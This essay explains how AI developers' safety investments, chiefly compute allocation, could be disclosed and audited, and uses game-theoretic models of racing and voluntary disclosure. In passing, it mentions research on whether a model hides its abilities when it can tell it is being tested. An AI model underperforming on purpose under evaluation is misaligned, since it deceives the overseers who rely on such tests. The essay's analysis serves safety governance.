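# Verifying AI developers' safety investments to make common safety standards easier to agree

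## What safety investment is, and who can see it

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. A developer's safety investment is the money, staff time and computing power it devotes to reducing the risks of its AI systems, chiefly that people will use them to do harm and that the systems will act in ways their makers did not intend. Developers publish a good deal about their safety work, but little of it lets an outsider check how much they do. This makes common safety standards hard to agree, because a company that devotes staff time and computing power to safety may fall behind one that only claims to. Researchers have therefore proposed that developers report their safety investments and that someone independent check the reports.

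### What a developer does with its compute

Compute is the processing work that AI chips do. People in the field count it in chip-hours, often converted to hours of a reference chip such as Nvidia's H100. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) sorts a developer's compute into three uses: serving customers, capability research (work that makes models more able) and safety research. All three draw on the same chips, so using more chip-hours for one leaves fewer for the others. In a financial filing that Gan quotes, Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool".

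The chips do four main jobs. They train models, which means adjusting billions of internal numbers until a model predicts text well or succeeds at practice tasks. They run experiments, such as training twenty small models on differently filtered data to decide how to filter the data for the large one. They run finished models for customers, which is called inference, for instance when a programmer asks a coding agent to fix a bug. They also monitor misuse, for instance when a small model checks incoming requests and flags requests for help with a weapon. Some chips sit idle, as spares or in racks not yet in use.

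*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a format for reporting how a company splits its compute and illustrates it with made-up numbers. In the example, 64 percent of compute goes to capability research, 19 percent to serving customers, and another 2 percent to customer traffic that the company later trains on. Misuse monitors and research with little effect on capability take 4 percent each, and 7 percent is idle.

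Safety work happens in several of these places. During training, a developer may filter weapons-related text out of the data. It may run experiments on whether a model hides its abilities when it can tell that it is being tested. Before a release, it may measure how much the model helps a novice who wants to make a pathogen. Monitoring a model in use can take a lot of compute. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that OpenAI put the extra compute for its new safety monitoring at about 20 percent. Other safety work needs hardly any compute. For example, a review board that can stop a launch takes staff time and, if it stops one, costs the developer revenue.

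Safety work has no clear boundary. An experiment that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may make it safer, and also makes it a better product. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of regulatory proposals from the research group AI Futures Project, predicts that most research will be a mixture of the two.

A safety share is safety investment as a fraction of some stated total, so it depends on which total is used. Suppose all the non-capability research in Dean and Larsen's example is safety research. The developer could then honestly report a share of 8 percent, by including the misuse monitors and dividing by all compute, or about 6 percent, by leaving the monitors out and dividing by research compute alone.

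### Who lacks which information

Rivals know each other's products, prices and published papers, and hear gossip from people who change jobs. They do not know how a competitor allocates its chips, or whether it skipped a test to make a launch date. Customers can try the product but cannot see the process behind it.

Investors can see somewhat more, including a developer's total spending on compute (nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 for Anthropic, according to You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*). Accounts may also separate compute for paying customers from all other compute, but the second category still combines safety research with capability research.

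Regulators have begun to receive documents about developers' safety practices, which several US state laws require developers to describe in public. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* supports those laws but argues that transparency alone is no longer sufficient. Developers write the descriptions themselves, and the AI Futures Project doubts that a regulator could tell safety research from capability research when the company knows so much more about the work. The public has the published documents and the news. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* concedes that the world "can't see" what is going on inside AI labs.

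Outside analysts can narrow the gap only a little. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates how much compute each large developer uses. For OpenAI, the analysts start from the electrical capacity the company has disclosed and work out which chips that power would run, which gives the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 1.25 to 2.19 million. For Anthropic, they rely on a leaked memo in which OpenAI estimated its rival's capacity. These are careful estimates, but the uncertainty about the total alone is about a quarter in either direction, several times larger than a safety share like the one in Dean and Larsen's example.

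A finished model is not a reliable guide to how much its developer invested in safety. Much safety work aims to prevent rare events, so a model that has caused no disaster in six months may have had careful makers or lucky ones. Two models may refuse the same dangerous request, one after months of work on the underlying behaviour and the other because a filter happens to catch the tester's wording. Some risks also arise before there is a product to examine. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, point out that a system can do harm even if the developer never releases it, for example while staff use it internally. They add that published test results seldom give enough detail for readers to know the exact test conditions, or whether the company softened or withheld bad findings.

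Public benchmarks, which are standard tests of ability, have a similar limitation. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that they cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development within a company. Even a perfect measure of a product's safety would be a poor guide to the developer's effort on safety, because a developer can spend heavily on a method that turns out not to work.

### Promise, disclosure, verified disclosure, standard

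People who discuss safety spending often conflate four different things. A hypothetical developer might announce, "We spend a tenth of our research compute on safety."

Suppose first that the company means this as a promise about next year. Nobody can check it on the day, and a good deal depends on the wording. OpenAI promised in 2023, as Gan notes, that a fifth of the compute it had secured by then would go to the problem of keeping superintelligent AI under control, spread over the next four years. That is a share of a fixed stock, and the company's total was growing fast. By the figures that Epoch AI cites, OpenAI's capacity went from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to about 1.9 gigawatts two years later. A fifth of the earlier figure is about 2 percent of the later one. (The true proportion may be higher, if "secured" included chips on order.)

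A year later the invented developer publishes a disclosure, its own statement of what it did. It reports using 50 million chip-hours for research, 5 million of them for safety. This is more useful than the promise because it is about the past and could turn out to be false. But outsiders still have only the company's word. The company might also have rented 20 million chip-hours of research compute from a cloud provider and left them out, and 2 million of the 5 million "safety" hours might have gone to experiments whose main effect was a more capable model. The real safety share would then be 3 million out of 70 million, or about 4 percent. Anthropic made a disclosure of this kind in September 2026, when it published its own compute split. The company said that it planned to bring in outside evaluators from several organisations to verify its safety practices and monitor such figures.

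The disclosure is verified when someone other than the developer checks that it is true and complete. An auditor could compare the reported chip-hours with all the chips that the company owns or rents, which might expose the missing 20 million. The auditor could also read the code behind a sample of the "safety" jobs and find some of the mislabelled 2 million. Dean and Larsen propose that the published report include an estimated error rate, any discrepancies that the auditor could not resolve, and descriptions of perhaps thirty non-capability projects, drawn at random in proportion to their compute. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, calls a regular report of this kind, checked by third-party auditors, a verified compute allocation disclosure (VCAD). A VCAD does not require the share to be large, and an auditor can confirm a figure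 of 1 percent as readily as one of 10 percent.

A safety standard is a rule that several developers have to meet, for example that each must use at least a tenth of its research compute for safety. To write such a rule, the parties must agree on what counts as research and as safety, what the minimum share is, and what happens to a company that falls short. Verification doesn't settle any of these questions. Developers could adopt the rule without a way to check compliance, but each would then be relying on the others' promises.

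### The idea of a verifiable claim

Most of this programme goes back to *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, an April 2020 report by Brundage, Avin and colleagues. By then more than 80 AI organisations had published ethics principles, but these were not binding, and outsiders could not easily judge whether a company followed them. Brundage, Avin and colleagues, who came from AI companies, universities and research institutes, asked how a developer could prove its good conduct. One of their guiding questions was whether a developer could verify that its competitors would follow best practices and not cut corners to gain an advantage.

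"Toward Trustworthy AI Development" defines a verifiable claim as a falsifiable statement whose likelihood can be assessed using evidence and arguments. This differs from formal verification in computer science, which seeks mathematical proof. A verifiable claim doesn't have to be certain, but it must be precise. An investigator could try to refute a statement about a named set of data rules, whereas "We will act in a way that aligns with society's interests" is far too vague.

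The paper also draws on a method from aviation and nuclear engineering that separates a claim, the evidence for it, and the argument that connects them. For the invented developer, the claim is that a tenth of its computing power goes to safety, and the evidence is a log of computing jobs. The argument, which is the part a sceptic would challenge, is that the log covers every chip and the jobs are labelled correctly.

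The 2020 report sorts the means of checking claims into three groups:

- **Institutions** shape people's incentives and make their conduct visible. The authors recommend outside audits, "red team" exercises in which specialists attack a system to find its flaws, rewards for people who report problems, and the sharing of incidents.
- **Software** gives evidence about particular AI systems. This group contains audit trails, research into how models reach their outputs, and techniques that protect private data during training.
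- **Hardware** covers the physical machines: chips with built-in security features, precise measurement of compute, and computing resources for academics so that they can test what companies say.

Verifying a safety share draws on all three, since it needs an auditor, a log and a count of the chips. The passage on measuring compute already contains the central idea of later proposals. An auditor who finds that a company has more computing power than it reported using on a project has a reason to ask what the rest was used for. But the 2020 paper recommended only that one or more developers account for a single project in great detail. It did not call for comprehensive reporting by every developer, because this would have real costs and unclear benefits. VCAD would cover the whole company and would be repeated over time.

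They also acknowledged limits to verification. A verifiable claim may go unchecked because nobody insists on checking it. When a check shows that a claim is false, the people the developer has harmed may lack the power to make it change course. Narrow claims are easier to verify than broad ones, but people usually care about the broad ones.

### Inputs, practices and results

That last difficulty is a reason to distinguish three kinds of claim. Claims about inputs concern what a developer spent, such as money, staff time or chip-hours. Claims about practices concern what the developer did, such as running a certain test before release or giving a review board the power to halt a launch. Claims about results concern how safe the system is.

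Inputs are the easiest to check, at least when the input is compute. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the United Nations' scientific advisers, lists the amount and allocation of compute among the things verifiers can check now or in the near future. Chips are physical objects with known speeds, and only a few companies have enough of them. Practices take more judgement to check, because an auditor has to read internal records, interview staff and decide whether a test was serious. Results are harder still, because testers can find failures but can never try every situation a model will encounter.

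The claims that are easiest to check are also the least directly related to whether a model is safe. The hypothetical developer could pass an audit of the tenth it devotes to safety and then release a model without testing it for dangerous abilities. It could also run every test and still miss a flaw. The AI Futures Project accepts this trade-off in its proposals. It considers a ceiling on risk the ideal rule, but it also sets out minimum compute shares, which are cruder but easier to audit. The later sections cover inputs first, then practices, and then what either can establish about results.

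Inputs received most of the attention in 2026 because of the debate over pacing, which means deliberately delaying when developers build AI of a given capability. That year, more than 1,000 employees of frontier developers signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to create tools for pacing. Lifland argues that nearly every pacing rule short of switching off the chips depends on verified disclosure of compute, because a developer could otherwise do the forbidden work on unmonitored chips.

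## How knowing a rival's safety effort changes a developer's own

Verified disclosure helps only if developers act on what they learn from it. Its supporters hope that a developer that sees its rivals taking care will take more care itself. This section assumes that every report is true and that rivals believe it, since whether to believe unchecked reports is a separate problem. Economists and political scientists have built several models of this situation, with conflicting results. The effect depends largely on what the developer learns, because learning that a rival is careful and learning that a rival is close behind can have opposite effects on its own safety effort.

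### Why a developer may invest too little

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) begin *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* with the ordinary reasons companies make safe products: customers avoid dangerous ones, courts award damages, and regulators set minimum requirements. If buyers and sellers knew exactly how much harm a product would do, these pressures could lead companies to invest about as much in safety as society would want.

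AI departs from that ideal in several ways. Customers cannot judge how safe a complex model is, so they cannot pay more for a safer one. Developers and regulators have trouble measuring the risk too. Much of the harm also falls on people who never bought the product. For example, a court may buy a tool for assessing defendants before trial, but if the tool is biased, it hurts the defendants. And since a company can lose no more than it owns, it has little financial reason to distinguish between a disaster that would bankrupt it and one ten times worse.

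Competition can also push developers to cut safety testing. If one developer cuts its testing to release a model sooner, its rivals expect to fall behind, which gives them a reason to cut theirs. Once all of them have done so, each is in roughly the same position as if none had, but their systems are more dangerous. Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible reason these companies don't race to the bottom in the same way is that regulation and liability make them pay for more of the harm they cause. They concede that the argument holds only if being first is a real advantage. In many industries latecomers do better, because they can copy the pioneer's research and avoid its mistakes.

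Askell and colleagues say that a developer "cooperates" when it keeps up an acceptable level of safety investment, and they identify five conditions that make this more likely:

- It is confident that the others will cooperate.
- Everyone gains a lot if all of them do.
- A developer that is careful alone does not lose much.
- A developer that exploits a careful rival does not gain much.
- Everyone does badly if nobody is careful.

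Information about a rival's safety effort makes a developer more or less confident about what the rival is doing, but it mostly doesn't change what the developer stands to gain or lose. Whether the information is enough to change the developer's own safety effort therefore depends on how large those gains and losses are.

### When information is enough

Suppose two developers can each be careful or fast. The table shows one developer's payoffs, in arbitrary units that combine profit with the value of avoiding a disaster. The other developer faces the same payoffs.

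| | Rival is careful | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer is careful** | 4 | 0 |
| **Developer is fast** | 3 | 2 |

Let p be the probability the developer assigns to its rival being careful. Being careful is worth 4p on average, and being fast is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Being careful is therefore at least as good as being fast only if 4p is at least 2 + p, which means p is at least 2/3.

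Suppose each developer thinks there is a one-half chance that the other will be careful. Care is then worth 2 on average and speed 2.5, so both go fast and get 2 each, although both would get 4 if both were careful. If each instead learns before choosing that the other is committed to care, care is worth 4 and speed 3, so both switch to care without fines, payments or a treaty. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts.

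True information can also make developers less careful. A developer that saw an 80 percent chance of its rival being careful would be careful too. If a report then revealed that the rival was going fast, the developer would also go fast, because its payoff would be 2 instead of 0. Disclosing low safety spending could therefore discourage companies that had believed their rivals' promises from being careful themselves.

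If the payoff for going fast against a careful rival rises from 3 to 5, going fast is worth 5p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 3p. This is more than the 4p from being careful, whatever the value of p. Even a developer that is certain its rival will be careful does better by going fast, because it gets 5 instead of 4. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and information alone no longer helps. The payoffs have to change, for example through a penalty for going fast.

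Statements by the heads of AI companies give some evidence that developers face a stag hunt rather than a prisoner's dilemma. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, quote an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too, answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Executives risk nothing by making such statements, however. Askell and colleagues also expect developers to gain more from exploiting a rival's caution when the race is close, so two companies could start in a stag hunt and end up in a prisoner's dilemma as the gap between them narrows.

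### When the choice repeats

Developers make this choice again with every model, and a company that cheats today may suffer for it later. A repeated version of the game can show this, using the same harder payoffs, in which a developer gets 5 for being fast against a careful rival. Both developers start out careful, but if either catches the other going fast, both go fast from then on.

Two numbers determine whether care can last. The discount factor d is what a payoff of 1 in the next round is worth today. It is lower for an impatient developer, or for one that expects the race to end soon. The detection probability q is the chance that a developer that secretly goes fast in one round gets caught. (How an auditor would catch it is a subject of its own.)

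A developer that cheats for one round gets 5 instead of 4, a gain of 1. If its rival finds out, it gets 2 instead of 4 in every later round. Those losses are worth 2d + 2d² + 2d³ and so on, which adds up to 2d/(1 − d). Cheating does not pay if the expected loss is at least as large as the gain:

q × 2d/(1 − d) ≥ 1, or q ≥ (1 − d)/(2d).

A 12.5 percent chance of detection is enough to deter cheating when d is 0.8, but the chance has to be 50 percent when d is 0.5. If d is below a third, even certain detection doesn't deter cheating, because the developer cares too little about the future. The same threshold applies to a developer that plans to cheat in every round, since it faces the same comparison each time.

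This result implies that auditors can deter a patient company from cheating even if they miss most cheating. Deterrence is harder if progress is very fast. Askell and colleagues note that rapid AI development may resemble a single round more than a repeated game, and a developer that thinks the next model will decide the race puts almost no weight on later rounds (d close to zero).

False alarms weaken the result. Let f be the chance in each round that an audit wrongly reports cheating, although both developers were careful, and so ends their cooperation. Cooperation is now worth less, because it may collapse anyway. Honesty also protects a developer less well, since cheating raises the chance of collapse only from f to q. The condition becomes

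q ≥ (1 − d)/(2d) + 3f/2.

When d is 0.8, raising the false alarm rate from zero to 5 percent raises the required detection probability from 12.5 to 20 percent. Even if nobody cheats, false alarms end cooperation after 20 rounds on average, and the developers lose a sixth of what it would otherwise have been worth to them. Some false alarms are likely when verifying safety spending, because two honest people can label the same mixed project differently.

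Developers could respond less drastically. Askell and colleagues point out that some forgiveness keeps an error or a misreading from starting a spiral of distrust. But forgiveness also reduces the penalty for cheating. If the two developers race for four rounds after a detection and then return to being careful, deterring cheating at d = 0.8 requires a detection probability of about 21 percent, even with no false alarms.

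Slow detection is similarly harmful. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that continuously adjust how fast they develop AI while safety knowledge improves at a steady rate. If either firm's technology gets ahead of that knowledge, both risk a disaster that would end their profits. Each sees the other's progress only when the other deploys a model, after a fixed delay. A firm that secretly speeds up can use the delay to build a lead that its rival cannot erase by racing afterwards.

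In Fudenberg and Koh's model, how much the delay in seeing a rival's work matters depends on the level of risk. When risk is low, firms cannot sustain a slow pace however short the delay. When risk is high enough, they can sustain one at any delay. At levels in between, they can do so only if the delay is shorter than a critical length. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms may benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress before deployment, for example through an embedded evaluator (an outside assessor with lasting access to a developer's staff and systems). But racing remains an equilibrium at every delay, so visibility alone does not slow firms that expect each other to race.

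*Racing to Ruin* finds that more transparency can sometimes discourage firms from stopping development early. In its model, a firm that stops cannot start again, and its rival learns of the stop after a random delay. Each firm is also unsure whether the other would ever stop. Faster detection makes stopping safer, because the rival will notice sooner and may follow, but it also reduces what a firm loses by waiting for its rival to stop first. At middling levels of trust, an improvement in transparency can therefore eliminate the outcome in which both stop early, and only a much larger improvement restores it. This effect depends heavily on stopping being irreversible. A developer that raises its safety spending this quarter can lower it again next quarter, so it risks less by moving first.

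### The argument that knowledge raises danger

*Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 technical report by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman published in *AI & Society* in 2016, makes the best-known case against openness. In its model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and some maximum µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster.

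A team's payoff is 1 if it wins and its AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e stands for enmity. At e = 1 a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster, and at e = 0 it does not mind who wins. Skill mostly decides the race when the maximum skill level, µ, is large, but when µ is small, a weak team can take the lead by dropping its precautions.

Armstrong and colleagues work out how much safety each team would choose under three conditions: no team knows any capability, including its own; each knows only its own; or each knows everyone's. Their formulas give these probabilities of disaster for two teams:

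| | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | Each knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| High enmity, skill matters more (e = 1, µ = 2) | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Lower enmity, skill matters less (e = 0.5, µ = 0.5) | 50% | 78% | 67% |

When teams know only their own capability, strong teams can be careful, while weak ones take risks. At e = 1, a team with capability x chooses safety level x/2, up to a maximum of 1. The stronger team wins, so the danger is greatest when both are weak.

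When everyone knows everyone's capability, the danger comes from close races. Suppose the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety level s. The second team can overtake by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, for a payoff of about s − Δ. If it stays behind, it gets (1 − e)s. It is willing to stay behind only if s is at most Δ/e, so that is the highest safety level the leader can choose without being overtaken. With e = 1 and a gap of 0.1, the leader chooses s = 0.1, and the chance of disaster is 90 percent. At least when µ is large, two teams are more likely to be close in capability than to both be weak, so public knowledge of capabilities is then the more dangerous condition.

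Armstrong and colleagues call this a curse of too much information. They suggest that it might be better to encourage teams to keep what they know secret where capability or enmity is high, although they add in a footnote that secrecy can hinder trust and agreements.

### Effort and capability in the same report

The model gives a reason for caution about revealing capability, but it is weak evidence against revealing safety effort. Each team in the model already predicts correctly how much safety the others will choose, so it would learn nothing new from a report on their effort. The teams also choose only once, so the model excludes the repeated dealings that made detection useful above.

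A small change to the model shows that knowing a rival's safety effort can remove the danger created by knowing its capability. Suppose both teams know that the capability gap is 0.2, and enmity is 0.5. In the original version, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60 percent. The expected payoffs are 0.4 for the leader and 0.2 for the second team. Now suppose the second team can visibly bind itself to complete safety before the leader chooses. The leader no longer needs to cut safety to stay ahead, so it wins with almost complete safety, and the payoffs rise to about 1 for the leader and 0.5 for the second team.

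In practice, disclosure is weaker than a binding promise, because a report on last quarter's safety effort does not commit a company to the same effort next quarter. It can substitute for such a promise only if others would detect a change in effort before the company had gained much from it.

The safest column of the table, where developers know no one's capabilities, is no longer achievable. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues could argue that AI researchers were effectively ignorant of their own capabilities, since nobody knew how hard the problem was or which approach would work. Today's developers constantly test their own models and can try their rivals' released ones. The realistic choice is between developers knowing mainly their own capabilities and knowing everyone's, and which is safer in the model depends on the levels of enmity and skill.

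But a compute report can reveal a developer's capability along with its safety effort. When the invented developer in the previous section reports 5 million safety chip-hours out of 50 million, its rivals can work out that 45 million went to other research, most of it probably aimed at more capable models. They can compare this with their own figure to judge how close the race is. Publishing only the safety share would reveal less, though rivals could still multiply it by an outside estimate of the total, such as Epoch AI's.

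In the experiment reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development in a simplified race. Their choices depended on what the opponent had done before and on who was ahead, and those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. Participants had far less at stake than a company would, but the result suggests that a report showing a rival to be both careful and well ahead could encourage a developer to be more careful while also pushing it to take more risks.

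Even a warning purely about safety can reveal a developer's progress. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, models a developer that finds verifiable evidence of a dangerous capability in its own system. A public warning lets others prepare, for instance by patching vulnerable software. But dangerous capabilities turn up more often in advanced projects, so the warning also suggests that the sender is ahead. A rival that thinks this is likely enough, and believes it can still catch up, may bring forward its next training run. The most advanced developers lose the most when a rival speeds up in this way, so they keep silent more often.

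Ding finds that if a developer's only reward for issuing a warning is a lower chance of an accident that would hurt it too, it will warn only when that benefit outweighs the added danger from a faster rival. Ding does not conclude that warnings do more harm than good, and also finds that adding a confidential channel alongside public warnings can sharply reduce how often each public warning sets off a pursuit. A compute report could use the same division, giving the auditor the totals and the public the share.

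No one knows whether real warnings have sped up rivals, as Ding acknowledges. There is better evidence that news of progress speeds them up. OpenAI says it started a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere.

### When knowing the gap makes a race safer

In *Racing to the Precipice*, the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) relax this assumption in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. Their model of two states racing for a dangerous military technology has a parameter, decisiveness, that sets how much a small lead matters. When decisiveness is low, the outcome depends largely on luck, and a state gains little by cutting its precautions. As decisiveness rises without limit, the results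 approach those of *Racing to the Precipice*.

Rivals that learn each other's capabilities compete less if they find they are far apart, but cut corners on safety if they find they are close. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge until decisiveness, the degree to which a lead improves the chance of winning, reaches 6. Above that, public knowledge is more dangerous. At 6, a state with a net lead of 0.1 has about a 65 percent chance of winning, on a scale where capability runs from 0 to 1.44. The curse of too much information, in which public knowledge makes a race more dangerous, therefore applies to races where small leads matter a good deal.

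Emery-Xu and colleagues admit that decisiveness is difficult to quantify, so it is hard to say where AI falls on this scale. But they expect decisiveness to be high when a new technology iterates on an existing one. Frontier AI models fit that description fairly well, which is a reason to take the warning about capability seriously.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the theory with historical cases. The Soviet launch of Sputnik in October 1957 revealed a close race, and the United States hurried to put up its own satellite within four months. In the missile race of the same period, the gap was hidden. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built rapidly in response, and by 1961 it had 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. These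 cases show that both effects can occur, but they are only a handful, chosen as illustrations, so they cannot show which effect is more common.

In their basic model, only the winner's precautions matter. If the loser's precautions matter too, as they would when several companies run powerful AI systems, each side in the model invests less in safety, because it bears the full cost of its own precautions but shares the benefit. A developer that sees a rival spending heavily on safety might then be tempted to leave the work to the rival.

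Close races are not always the most dangerous. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) study when states deploy a technology before they have learned how to limit its risks. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard holds back from risky technology unless it catches up. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite earlier work by Stafford and co-authors in which a larger gap lowers the risk when hostility is low and raises it when hostility is high. A very hostile rival that learns it is far behind may therefore take more risks.

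Developers can go further than reporting their safety spending and share their safety methods. However, *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, a post that introduces an interactive model of risky AI competition, warns that technical safety research alone may not be enough to make AI safe. If a new method makes safety cheaper, a developer can use the saving to lower its risk or to build a more capable system at the same risk. The second option is attractive in a tight race, so more safety work across the industry may not reduce danger by an equal amount.

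Sharing discoveries works better as part of a bargain. In *The IAEA Solution* (2022), named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, Stafford and Trager model a leader that shares some of its discoveries with a laggard, which in return agrees not to pursue one dangerous kind of technology. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states that give up nuclear weapons similarly get help with civilian nuclear power. Cash payments might fail because a laggard that accepted them could fall so far behind that the leader no longer had any reason to keep paying. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard strong enough to resume the race if the leader breaks the agreement. The bargain can hold even if neither side can monitor the other perfectly.

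When the rewards for winning are high, such a bargain can prevent a race only if the gap between the leader and the laggard is neither too large nor too small. If the laggard is too far behind, the leader has little reason to make a deal. The two sides therefore need at least a rough idea of how far apart they are. In *Racing to the Precipice*, that same knowledge makes a close race more dangerous.

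## When a developer's own report can be believed

The discussion so far of how developers react to each other's safety reports assumes that they believe them. But each developer writes its own report, and it gains from looking careful whether or not it is. Economists have studied when people can trust such voluntary reports. In the most favourable case, where outsiders can recognise a false figure, companies publish without being forced to, because silence makes them look bad. AI developers are some way from that case, and the evidence on what they publish suggests that they lose little by staying silent.

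### Why silence can give a developer away

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of the argument in 1981. Suppose developers' safety shares are spread evenly between 0 and 20 percent. Each developer knows its own share and can publish it or say nothing. A developer benefits more when outsiders believe its share is higher. Publishing is free, and outsiders would spot a false figure at once.

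If nobody publishes, outsiders assume that every developer has the average share, 10 percent. Every developer above 10 percent then gains by publishing. Once they have done so, the silent developers have shares between 0 and 10 percent, so outsiders lower their estimate for them to 5 percent. Developers above 5 percent then gain by publishing, which lowers the estimate for the rest to 2.5 percent, and so on. This process, which economists call unravelling, stops only when every developer has published, except perhaps one with a share of zero, which has nothing to gain.

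Even a developer that devotes only 1 percent of its resources to safety publishes that figure, since outsiders would otherwise assume it was lower. If this were true of AI developers, governments could leave disclosure voluntary and focus on making the figures checkable.

### Where the argument breaks down

If outsiders cannot check the figures, a developer with a share of 2 percent can report 20 percent without penalty. Every developer has the same reason to exaggerate, so outsiders learn nothing from the published figures and go back to assuming 10 percent for everyone. The most careful developers lose the most because they cannot show that they are more careful than the others.

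Even honest developers have some freedom in what they report. The company in Dean and Larsen's example could truthfully give its safety share as 8 percent or about 6 percent, depending on what it counted. Readers who expect every company to choose the flattering definition will discount all the figures, including those from companies that chose the strict one.

Reporting may also be costly, as Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983. An AI developer would have to pay for staff time and perhaps an audit, and its report might help its rivals. Suppose publishing costs a developer as much as having outsiders think its share 3 percentage points lower. If every developer below some threshold t stays silent, outsiders assume that the silent ones average t/2. A developer exactly at the threshold does equally well either way, so

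t − 3 = t/2, which gives t = 6.

Developers below 6 percent therefore don't publish, and outsiders assume that they average 3 percent. A developer at 5 percent stays silent even though outsiders underrate it, because publishing would leave it with the equivalent of 2 percent. In this example the threshold is always twice the cost of publishing, and if that cost is 10 points or more, no developer publishes.

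Publishing is unlikely to hurt every developer equally. If compute reports spur rivals on, as safety warnings can in Ding's model, publishing might hurt a leading developer more, say by the equivalent of 7 points. That developer would then stay silent at any share below 14 percent, so outsiders could not infer from its silence that it was careless.

Paying developers to report can intensify the race between them. Ding finds that a moderate reward produces more warnings and makes rivals more likely to speed up after each one. The mix of advanced and less advanced developers issuing warnings stays the same, so someone who studied only the published warnings would not notice that the race had intensified.

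Outsiders also may not know whether a company has the information, a problem Ronald Dye identified in 1985. Suppose one developer in nine has never worked out its safety share and cannot prove that it hasn't. Of nine typical developers, one has no figure, and two of the other eight have shares below 5 percent. If those three stay silent, the best estimate of their average share is (10 + 2.5 + 2.5)/3, or 5 percent. Developers below 5 percent are better off staying silent, because outsiders can't distinguish them from developers with no figure, so unravelling stops there. If half of all developers had no figure, it would stop at about 8.3 percent.

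An AI company can plausibly excuse not reporting its safety share by saying it hasn't calculated it, because someone first has to sort its research projects into safety and capability. This excuse also gives a developer that expects a low figure a reason not to calculate it. Requiring every developer to calculate its share, even if it keeps the result private, would remove this excuse.

### Costly signals

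A developer that cannot prove its claims may still persuade people by doing something that would not be worthwhile for an insincere one. Economists call this a costly signal. Suppose a reputation for care is worth 10 to a developer, in sales, recruitment and goodwill from regulators. It can earn this reputation by holding back a finished model for three months of outside testing. The delay costs a careful developer 6, because it would have spent much of that time testing anyway, but costs a careless one 12. Only the careful developer accepts the delay, so outsiders can take it as evidence of care. If the reputation were worth 15, the careless developer would accept the delay too, and outsiders would learn nothing from it.

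In April 2026, Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. It restricted access to the model and launched Project Glasswing, a programme to help defenders patch the affected systems. Keeping a strong model off the general market means giving up sales, which a company indifferent to the danger would have little reason to do.

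But the announcement also advertised how capable the model was. Ding recounts that OpenAI's chief executive described the presentation as "fear-based marketing". If the publicity was worth more than the lost sales, a careless company with an equally strong model might have made the same announcement. Outsiders cannot tell whether it was, because they do not know how much revenue Anthropic gave up. Even a sincere announcement of this kind covers only one decision about one model, so it is weak evidence of how much the developer invests in safety overall.

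### Why rivals distrust warnings

A developer has a reason to make its safety spending look large when it reports it. It may also have a reason to exaggerate when it warns a rival about danger, because a frightened rival might slow down. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, studies this problem by modeling two competing labs, each with a private early warning system that may produce evidence of an approaching danger. Each lab decides whether to undertake a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other.

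The labs can get stuck with thresholds for action that are too high. In an invented example, a lab might be willing to start the project at a 10 percent risk of disaster if its rival did the same. But it fears losing its place in the race if it acts alone, so it waits for evidence of a 40 percent risk. If its rival reasons the same way, neither acts on evidence of a 25 percent risk, although both would have been willing to act together. The paper's term for this is a hysteresis trap. Hysteresis is the tendency of a system to stay in its current state after conditions have changed enough to justify leaving it.

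In the model, a lab can undermine trust in the evidence it shares by disclosing selectively to make a warning look more severe. For example, suppose each safety test has a 60 percent chance of an alarming result if the danger is real and a 20 percent chance if it isn't, and the lab's rival initially thinks the two cases equally likely. Three alarming results from three tests should raise the rival's estimate of the probability of danger to 96 percent. If the rival knows that the lab ran ten tests and showed it only three alarming results, the estimate should rise to only about 75 percent, because ten tests would produce at least three alarming results about a third of the time even if there were no danger.

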